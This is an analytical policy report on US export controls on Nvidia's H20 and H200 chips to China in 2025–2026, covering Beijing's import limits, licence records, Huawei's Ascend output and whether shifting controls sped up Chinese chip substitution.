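Chinese companies did not rush to stock up on H20s in the autumn of 2025, even though the window for buying them looked short. Huang said in late August, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*, "There is interest in our H20s; we have supply ready to ship." Buyers were weighing what they would lose without the chip, while Beijing was also weighing the sales Huawei would lose and the extra leverage Washington would gain.

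Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The competition is real, but Nvidia had a reason to stress it, since the company has long argued that controls strengthen its rivals. The H20 had brought in $4.6 billion in ten weeks, and buyers probably did not lose interest on their own within four months. A year later, Nvidia (2026) said more simply that the US government had licensed the sales and the Chinese government had restricted them.

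Nvidia's accounts show little sign that Chinese customers redirected their orders through other countries. Revenue billed to Singapore rose 80 percent to $10.1 billion in the July quarter, but Nvidia told investors that US-based customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed there. Billing records cannot rule out later resale or smuggling.

### A licence with a price

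In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China, but no regulation followed. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told Bloomberg that the company would not have to pay "until I see something that is a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. In November Nvidia still described the payment as an "expectation" of US officials, who wanted "15% or more". It also warned that a formal demand could lead to litigation, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

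The money turned out to be trivial, since 15 percent of $50 million is $7.5 million. The $5 billion that Kress had thought possible would have yielded $750 million. The arrangement's larger effect was to weaken the official reason for the ban. In April officials had said that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and a payment to the US government does not reduce that risk. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete", and if he was right, there had been little security reason to ban it four months earlier.

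A defender could reply that officials had reassessed the risk and decided that H20 sales were harmless, or even useful for holding back Huawei, so the fee was the price of a valuable permission. That position is consistent about security, but it makes poor sense as a sliding-scale policy. If the government wants Nvidia to take customers from Huawei, it should not charge Nvidia for every sale. Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass the fee on to customers, in which case the fee would have reduced Nvidia's incentive to compete in China.

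The fee also weakened the credibility of Washington's threats and assurances. Companies and governments that see officials drop a security objection for a share of revenue have reason to think other restrictions are negotiable too. The unwritten charge of "15% or more" offered no assurance, since officials could raise it or withdraw the licences.

### Whether the reversal turned Beijing against American chips

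Some evidence suggests that the July reversal did more than the April ban to persuade Beijing that US supply was unsafe. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s in early 2025 despite the 2024 guidance, but almost none after Washington allowed sales again and Beijing issued new notices. US officials' explanations for the reversal probably increased the distrust. Remarks by Lutnick, Bessent and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spread on Chinese social media, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Readers took them as an admission that Washington was selling a downgraded chip to hold Huawei back. Rhodium Group warned in July that talk of addiction would strengthen Chinese officials who wanted self-reliance.

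The timing of the notices is weaker evidence than it seems, because Beijing had no need to discourage purchases between April and July, when Nvidia could not legally sell the H20 to China. July was Beijing's first chance to respond to the ban by refusing the chip, so the notices would probably have appeared then whether the ban or the reversal had changed its mind.

China had also favoured domestic chips well before 2025. Consistent with that preference, regulators advised against the H20 in 2024, and China's economic planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that year that technically barred new H20 installations. Rhodium Group dates the surge in China's self-reliance drive to the October 2022 controls. Before the regulator summoned Nvidia, Rhodium predicted that H20 sales would not stop Chinese investment in Huawei's chips and software.

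China's regulator publicly objected to US proposals for tracking chips, not to the ban or its reversal. Nvidia later told investors that the regulator's public questions about the H20 had discouraged customers. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the regulator summoned the company days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm, so Beijing may also have been bargaining.

But a long-standing preference for Chinese chips cannot explain why Beijing let companies buy so many H20s in early 2025 and then restricted sales that autumn. The ban seems the more likely main cause of the change. It showed that Washington could, without notice, stop sales of a chip built to comply with its rules, even with billions of dollars of orders outstanding. The reversal and the talk of addiction then made it easier for Beijing to justify refusing the chip, and may have hardened its position.

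Nvidia sold no H20s to China just before the reversal and almost none after it, so sales figures cannot settle the question. They do show that lifting the ban did not restore the trade it had stopped. Washington reopened sales with a promise to Nvidia, but it could not make Beijing willing to depend on those sales again.

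## Nvidia's H200: approved in December 2025, no longer shipped by November 2026

In July 2025, the Trump administration reopened H20 sales on the basis of a promise to Nvidia and an unwritten fee. Five months later it offered China a much stronger chip, the H200, this time under a published rule with detailed conditions. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Nvidia seems to have sold them only a small share of the chips that US officials licensed. By November 2026 it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

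### The offer and its conditions

President Trump announced the change on social media on December 8, 2025. He said other chipmakers would get a similar offer and the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X qualify. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, said in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is similar to the sliding-scale argument for the H20.

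The rule contains no charge, but the administration raised tariffs in parallel on chips within the same performance thresholds, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States and requires testing there. A chip bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, where a 25 percent tariff applies. An import tariff probably also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had put the H20 fee in legal doubt.

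To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The amount of a product sent to China and Macau, measured by TPP, may not exceed half of what US customers have received since it went on sale.
- The exports may not delay any US order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- Military users and companies on the Entity List may neither receive the chips nor use them remotely.
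- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent US laboratory must check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample.

The volume limit counts every unit sold in the United States since launch, so an older chip with a long sales record has a large allowance. The limit does not directly cap China's total computing power, but it could still block very large orders. Nvidia and AMD eventually asked to export more than 3.4 million chips, which would have required US sales of about 6.8 million of the same products.

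The supply condition is harder to meet when factories are running at capacity. If the Institute for Progress is right that making H200s delays B200s, an exporter could truthfully certify only chips from existing stock or spare capacity.

The rule also restricts model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will share weights trained on the chips with users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download. BIS has no obvious way to tell which chips were used to train a published model.

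Officials kept several ways to stop sales without changing the policy. They can refuse any application. They can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the laboratory's clients until those clients find another. A published rule is a better assurance than the promise Nvidia received about the H20, but it does not commit the government to approving any application.

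### Beijing's changing instructions

Beijing seemed at first to refuse the H200, as it had the H20. By the time BIS posted the rule in January, the White House adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

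Chinese officials relaxed their position in July. They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, they wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors.

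The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent by August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. One source said that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each in recent months.

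Beijing's July instructions appear to ration American chips by use. Chinese chips had yet to match the H200, which is especially useful for training. Allowing H200s for training helped developers where they had the fewest alternatives, while inference remained a large market for Chinese chipmakers. This may also help explain why Beijing had kept out the H20, whose main strength was inference.

Chinese companies still wanted more American hardware than Beijing allowed. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, one source told Reuters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing could still block those imports.

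US policy made the bottleneck worse. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company that could not bring its H200s into the mainland had little chance of getting a licence to install them in another country.

### Approvals and deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

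As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to the Associated Press story *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). These four account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

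All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS's rule has its own definitions of military users and military uses, so the listings do not prove that BIS broke it. Some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts for some sales. Nvidia said that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorised.

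U.S. records show that officials approved AI chips for China from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Triolo had earlier written that officials had approved no H200 exports by late February. The early approvals may have been for AMD's chip, or Triolo may not have known about them.

An approval only allows a company to ship, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The best evidence of deliveries comes from Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. That was 2.2 percent of Nvidia's reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, and about half of its revenue from the much weaker H20 over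 ten weeks in early 2025.

Nvidia did not disclose how many chips it sold. A year earlier, the servers cost about $35,000 per chip, including the other server parts. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 chips. Nvidia probably charged less, so the number may have been closer to 100,000. Either figure is consistent with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion covered all of them, Nvidia would have charged an average of $4,000 per chip, less than half what Chinese companies paid for the older A800 in 2023. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips or recorded some sales in another quarter, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

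### Why Nvidia stopped

On November 17 Kress told investors, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Three days later an Nvidia spokesperson confirmed that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals.

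Kress also left Chinese sales out of the forecast for the next quarter, but that is weaker evidence of a change than the halt in shipments. Nvidia had assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in its previous forecast too, and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there.

Beijing's import limits are the simplest explanation. Hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more, however much Chinese companies wanted them. The limits could also explain why there were few new orders, since a company that cannot get an import permit has no reason to order more chips. This explanation does not require any change at Nvidia or in Washington.

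Nvidia also had its own reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, had resigned as chief executive the week before amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A temporary chief executive might well have judged that 2 percent of data centre revenue was not worth risking another scandal. But Kress did not say when shipments stopped, so the decision may have come before Huang left.

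Political pressure is the third possible reason for the halt. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* describes closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales after Huang's departure, and some members of Congress had been trying to limit those sales since 2025. But the administration did not publicly ask Nvidia to stop. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", a day after a new rule curbed Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS defended its H200 licensing the same day. The House committee released its records two days after Kress's announcement, so their release cannot have caused the halt, although Nvidia may have expected it.

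Beijing's limits probably account for most of the low sales, because they were in place long before Nvidia's crisis. The crisis may explain why the company stopped completely instead of still shipping small numbers. If Beijing admits the chips in Hong Kong and Nvidia still refuses to send more, the company's own caution or pressure from Washington will seem the better explanation.

### The forecasts of December 2025

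When Trump announced the sales, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, it would at least triple the AI computing power China could add that year. He said DeepSeek and other Chinese developers might then close the gap with US laboratories, and China might start competing with US companies to build data centres around the world.

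McGuire's claim implies that China could otherwise add the equivalent of at most 1.5 million H200s, because three million more would not triple any larger number. The table uses 1.5 million as the baseline and counts each AMD chip as one H200. Its percentages would all be higher if the true baseline was below 1.5 million.

| Quantity | Chips | Increase over the baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
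| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | More than 3.4 million | More than 225% | ABC News |
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 200% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Approved by May 11, 2026 | 879,868 | 59% | ABC News |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | 40% if admitted | AsiaOne |
| Beijing's possible total for training | Fewer than 200,000 | Less than 13% | AsiaOne |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25 | Roughly 70,000 to 100,000 | 5% to 7% | Estimate from Nvidia's sales |

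McGuire was about right on how many chips the companies would try to sell, but BIS approved only a quarter of them by May, and Beijing held back most of what followed. His warning assumed three million exports, so the low deliveries do not refute it, but they mean that 2026 is no real test of whether large H200 sales would help Chinese developers catch up. The table leaves out smuggled chips, which would add to China's total.

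His colleague Michael Horowitz came closer to the outcome. He noted early reports that China might reject the offer, as it had with the H20, and suggested it might then demand Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation. China did hold back most of the H200s, though it never refused them entirely.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that China would learn from the reversal that Washington backs down under pressure, which would weaken future controls. Sales figures cannot show whether Chinese leaders drew that conclusion. She also expected China to buy American chips for immediate needs while working towards independence, and the July instructions fit that expectation well.

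The administration's own prediction also held up poorly. Kessler's argument depended on Chinese developers buying enough H200s to keep working with American hardware and software. Buying 70,000 to 100,000 chips in a quarter probably had little effect on their habits, and the higher price of H200 servers gave them another reason to look for alternatives.

### Four parties to every sale

An H200 reaches a Chinese data centre only if Washington licenses it, Nvidia ships it, a Chinese company buys it and Beijing lets it in. Suppose, with invented figures, that each is 80 percent likely to agree in a given quarter and that they decide independently. The chance of a sale is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If Washington is certain to agree, the chance rises only to about 51 percent. Real decisions are not independent, since Beijing responds to Washington and Nvidia responds to both, but the example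 shows why US permission alone may not restore trade.

This creates a problem for any AI safety agreement that offers chips as a reward. Washington can cut off legal sales by itself, but it can't deliver on a promise of supply without the other three. Beijing can hardly accuse Washington of breaking its word if Beijing itself keeps the chips out, but it has a fair complaint if an American company stops shipping under valid licences, even though the US government has withdrawn nothing. An agreement would therefore need a supply contract that binds the seller and a commitment from the Chinese government to admit the chips.

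Beijing's restrictions also weaken the threat of a US cut-off. By keeping most H200s out, Beijing has shown that it is willing to do without them, at least for a while, even if Chinese companies would rather have them. A new US ban might also come too late for the chips in Hong Kong. At the relative performance that DeepSeek's researchers measured, 600,000 H200s would match about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it could sell them elsewhere, as it did with some of its unsold H20s. If Chinese companies own them, Beijing could let them into the mainland after a ban, and Washington would have to rely on the buyers to obey US law.

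## Huawei's Ascend chips: did unstable controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Beijing could leave most H200s in Hong Kong because Chinese companies had another source of AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei supplied more than a quarter of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but over the whole year it will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. US controls very likely pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. It is much harder to tell whether the reversals of 2025 and 2026 made them switch faster than steady controls would have.

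### What Huawei has to replace

To do without Nvidia, China needs a competitive chip design, a factory that can make it, fast memory, a network that links thousands of chips, and software that developers are willing to use.

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 but more than three times that of the H20. Huawei can therefore now design chips with more processing power than a US limit set at the H20's level would allow China to import. The H20 does, however, match the best version of the 950 on memory bandwidth.

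Fabrication is harder because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A chip designer can make up for low density with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, probably to get more working chips out of SMIC.

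That choice reduced performance. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the older Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and the newer 950 at about 0.5. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, and performance on this measure fell as Huawei moved to Chinese silicon. However, the 950 can use low-precision number formats that the 910C lacks.

Memory is the bottleneck for Ascend production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT. Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. One version of the 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. It suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt, because that stage depends less on bandwidth. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer.

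Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in networking. It already sells a system that links 384 chips over its fastest connections, and it planned to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot sustain that across 8,192 chips, so distant ones must share links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to tell how much this slows real work.

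The last step is software, where developers have struggled with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

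Huawei has made progress since then. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Post-training refines a model after the main training run, the stage that DeepSeek had been unable to complete on Ascend chips. Huawei also designed the 950's hardware to support the way CUDA programs run, which should make it easier for developers to move their code to Ascend.

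### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reaches the total by adding up the memory that Huawei can get from each source:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
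| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total reassuringly matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but the two figures are not fully independent because the 750,000 also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, since Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative.

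The computing power of 1.5 million Ascends equals that of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips equals 23 million H100s, roughly 25 times as much. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out in 2026. The two-thirds whose memory China could supply would equal about 2 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM and no slower memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

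Estimates of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output differ mostly because they treat foreign parts differently. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 to one. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei using only Chinese HBM, but about eight times its estimate for Huawei's likely total output in 2026. The total-output estimate is a better guide to what Chinese companies can buy now, while the Chinese-HBM estimate is closer to what they could count on if smuggling stopped and the stockpile were gone.

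Huawei looks much stronger when measured by its share of the Chinese market. The research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34 percent and Huawei at 28 percent of data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 units, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, according to a Chinese version of the Reuters story, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). To reach Epoch AI's total, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half. That is a steep increase, but the 950DT was due to enter mass production only in those months.

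Nvidia's figure of 678,000 is harder to explain, because the company sold almost no H20s to China in late 2025 and the first H200s seem to have arrived only in the summer of 2026. IDC did not specify which products it counted or whether they included the newer B200 and B300. Many could be weaker graphics cards that need no licence, or restricted chips that reached China without one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes an Nvidia filing in which the company called itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market.

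*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts Chinese suppliers above half of the market. IDC's figures are compatible with that, since Huawei and the next four Chinese makers together had 47 percent and IDC tracks six more. But unit share is a poor measure of computing power when one company's chips may be several times as fast as another's.

### Horinger and DeepSeek's traffic

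Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in November 2026, measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the share could be from 3 to 12 percent even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Of the other Chinese sites reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

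China has plenty of electricity for sites like this, so chips are the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

Chinese chips have advanced further in daily use than Horinger's size suggests. In December 2026 DeepSeek released its code for running its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and the system typically began to answer after 277 milliseconds.

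Much of that speed comes from caching, which reuses earlier calculations when text repeats. The cache supplied 97.2 percent of the input, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. This makes DeepSeek's figures weak evidence of the chip's raw speed, though they are good evidence of a working commercial service.

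Even so, the change is large. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. When DeepSeek V4 was released, the South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on US chips for training. Substitution in inference also helps with training. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told the science newspaper that moving services to domestic chips could free high-end chips for developing the next generation of models.

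A new US cut-off would therefore damage Chinese AI services less than it would have in 2025, but it could still hold back the training of frontier models. Leverage over training is more useful than leverage over services for an agreement that limits large training runs. A cut-off would be much less effective against a country that wanted to run many copies of a model it already had.

### Why uncertainty can slow substitution or speed it up

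Economists usually expect uncertainty to delay investment. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained that when a company cannot get its money back, it may gain by waiting until it knows more, even if the investment already looks profitable. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão applied the idea to trade and found that Portuguese firms entered European markets after Portugal joined the European Community in 1986 partly because membership removed the risk of worse terms later.

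Applied to chips, the theory implies that unstable controls would slow Chinese substitution compared with a ban that everyone expected to last. If Washington might reopen Nvidia sales, a Chinese developer has a reason to put off rewriting its software for Ascend, and a memory maker has a reason to put off building a new factory. The same uncertainty discourages new commitments to Nvidia, but most Chinese developers already have CUDA code, so for them waiting means staying with Nvidia.

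In a hypothetical example, moving a company's software to Ascend would cost 100 million yuan. The move would be worth 180 million yuan if Nvidia's chips remain unavailable and 40 million if they become available again. The company will find out which after a year, but waiting until then would reduce the 180 million to 160 million.

| Situation | Chance that Nvidia's chips return | Gain from moving now | Gain from waiting | Better choice |
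|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting US ban | 0% | 80 million | 60 million | Move now |
| Washington may reopen sales | 50% | 10 million | 30 million | Wait |
| Washington may reopen sales, but Beijing will probably refuse the chips | 20% | 52 million | 48 million | Move now |
| Washington may reopen sales and then ban them again | 50% | 35 million | 30 million | Move now |

In the second row, a company that moves now gains 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40 − 100 = 10 million. A company that waits pays for the move only if the chips stay unavailable, and gains 0.5 × (180 − 20 − 100) = 30 million. Moving at once is the better choice only if the chance that the chips become available is below 25 percent.

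The third row shows how Beijing's advice against buying American chips can cancel out the hope that a US reversal creates. If Washington is 50 percent likely to reopen sales and Beijing is 40 percent likely to admit the chips, the chance of getting them is only 20 percent. Beijing's conduct over the H20 and H200 had roughly this effect.

In the fourth row, the company expects any reopening to be temporary, so Ascend software is worth 90 million as insurance, rather than 40 million, even if the chips return. The effect of a reversal on substitution therefore depends on what buyers learn from it. One loosening after a long ban gives them hope, but after several changes in both directions they may stop counting on any permission.

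State funding also encourages companies to move early, but its timing matters. If Beijing offered the company in the second row 30 million yuan this year only, moving now would gain it 40 million, so it would stop waiting. If the same subsidy were still available next year, waiting would be worth 45 million, and the company would wait.

Chinese companies have behaved as if both forces were at work. Their demand for H200s shows that they had not given up on American hardware, but they also wanted more Ascends than Huawei could make. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei put its international plans on hold in September 2026 because of demand at home. But a general shortage of computing power would produce the same pattern, since a company short of chips will take both.

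### What studies of Chinese firms found

Several economists have measured how Chinese companies responded to earlier US restrictions. The most detailed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule listed 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The study compares two groups of Chinese firms before and after 2007: those that had imported controlled goods and those that had imported only the dropped ones.

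Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, and the increases grew over time. Their Chinese suppliers applied for 361 percent more patents related to the controlled goods, but their other patent applications did not rise significantly.

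These effects are large, and the comparison is better than most, though imperfect. Officials dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the military, so the goods that stayed on the list were more strategic. China's long-term plan to develop its own technology, adopted in 2006, may have favoured the same fields. Liu and colleagues adjust for firms' earlier growth and research, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

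Studies disagree about how the Entity List affects innovation at Chinese firms. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also used matching, on data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, found that being added to the Entity List significantly raised research spending and patent applications.

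The results for suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that after US sanctions on Chinese customers, Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 percent more than market movements would predict, while American suppliers' shares lost 2.93 percent. Investors apparently expected orders to move to Chinese companies. For AI chips, these results suggest that controls help companies that sell replacements more reliably than they help companies that lose their imports. Huawei is in both groups because it sells a replacement for Nvidia's chips and cannot buy TSMC's dies.

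These five studies measure what happened when Washington imposed a restriction, and four of them use data that end by 2022, well before the first reversal in May 2025. The studies support the claim that controls can stimulate Chinese research, but they cannot show that lifting, suspending and reimposing controls stimulates it more than leaving them unchanged.

### What China would have built anyway

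China was pursuing its own chips long before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. The United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so even before the 2022 controls, Huawei had strong reasons of its own to find Chinese suppliers.

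Huawei stayed on the Entity List while Washington banned and reopened sales of the H20 and then approved the H200, so the reversals did not change its position as a buyer. They affected Huawei only by giving its customers more or less reason to buy Ascend chips. The timing also makes a large effect on the chips themselves less likely. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, less than a year after the H20 ban. Designing an advanced chip usually takes longer than that, so the project very likely began before the first reversal.

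The US kept its controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which have the most influence on how many chips China can make. These controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain but also make it harder to build. Epoch AI concludes that they have slowed Huawei and raised its costs without stopping it. Because memory limited production and Huawei could not meet demand, extra orders from worried customers could hardly have added many chips in 2026.

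Unstable controls could increase China's chip output later by making new factories look like a safer investment. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. But CXMT was already stockpiling tools in 2024 because it feared tighter controls, before Washington had loosened any.

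Gaps in the tool controls also influence what Chinese companies try. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of processing silicon inside its Ascend chips in 2030 to make up for the low transistor density of SMIC's chips. China can still import most of the machines needed to bond the layers. At Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Some of those orders may be for Huawei's plans, and some may come from buyers who expect Washington to restrict these machines.

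If unstable controls sped up substitution, they most likely did so through software. A developer can move a model to new chips in months, without lithography machines or HBM factories. Each serious user also finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips easier to use for the next user. The H20 ban and Beijing's advice against buying the chip gave developers a reason to start switching, and DeepSeek's Ascend service shows how far one of them had got by December 2026. But a permanent H20 ban would have given them the same reason, and perhaps a stronger one.

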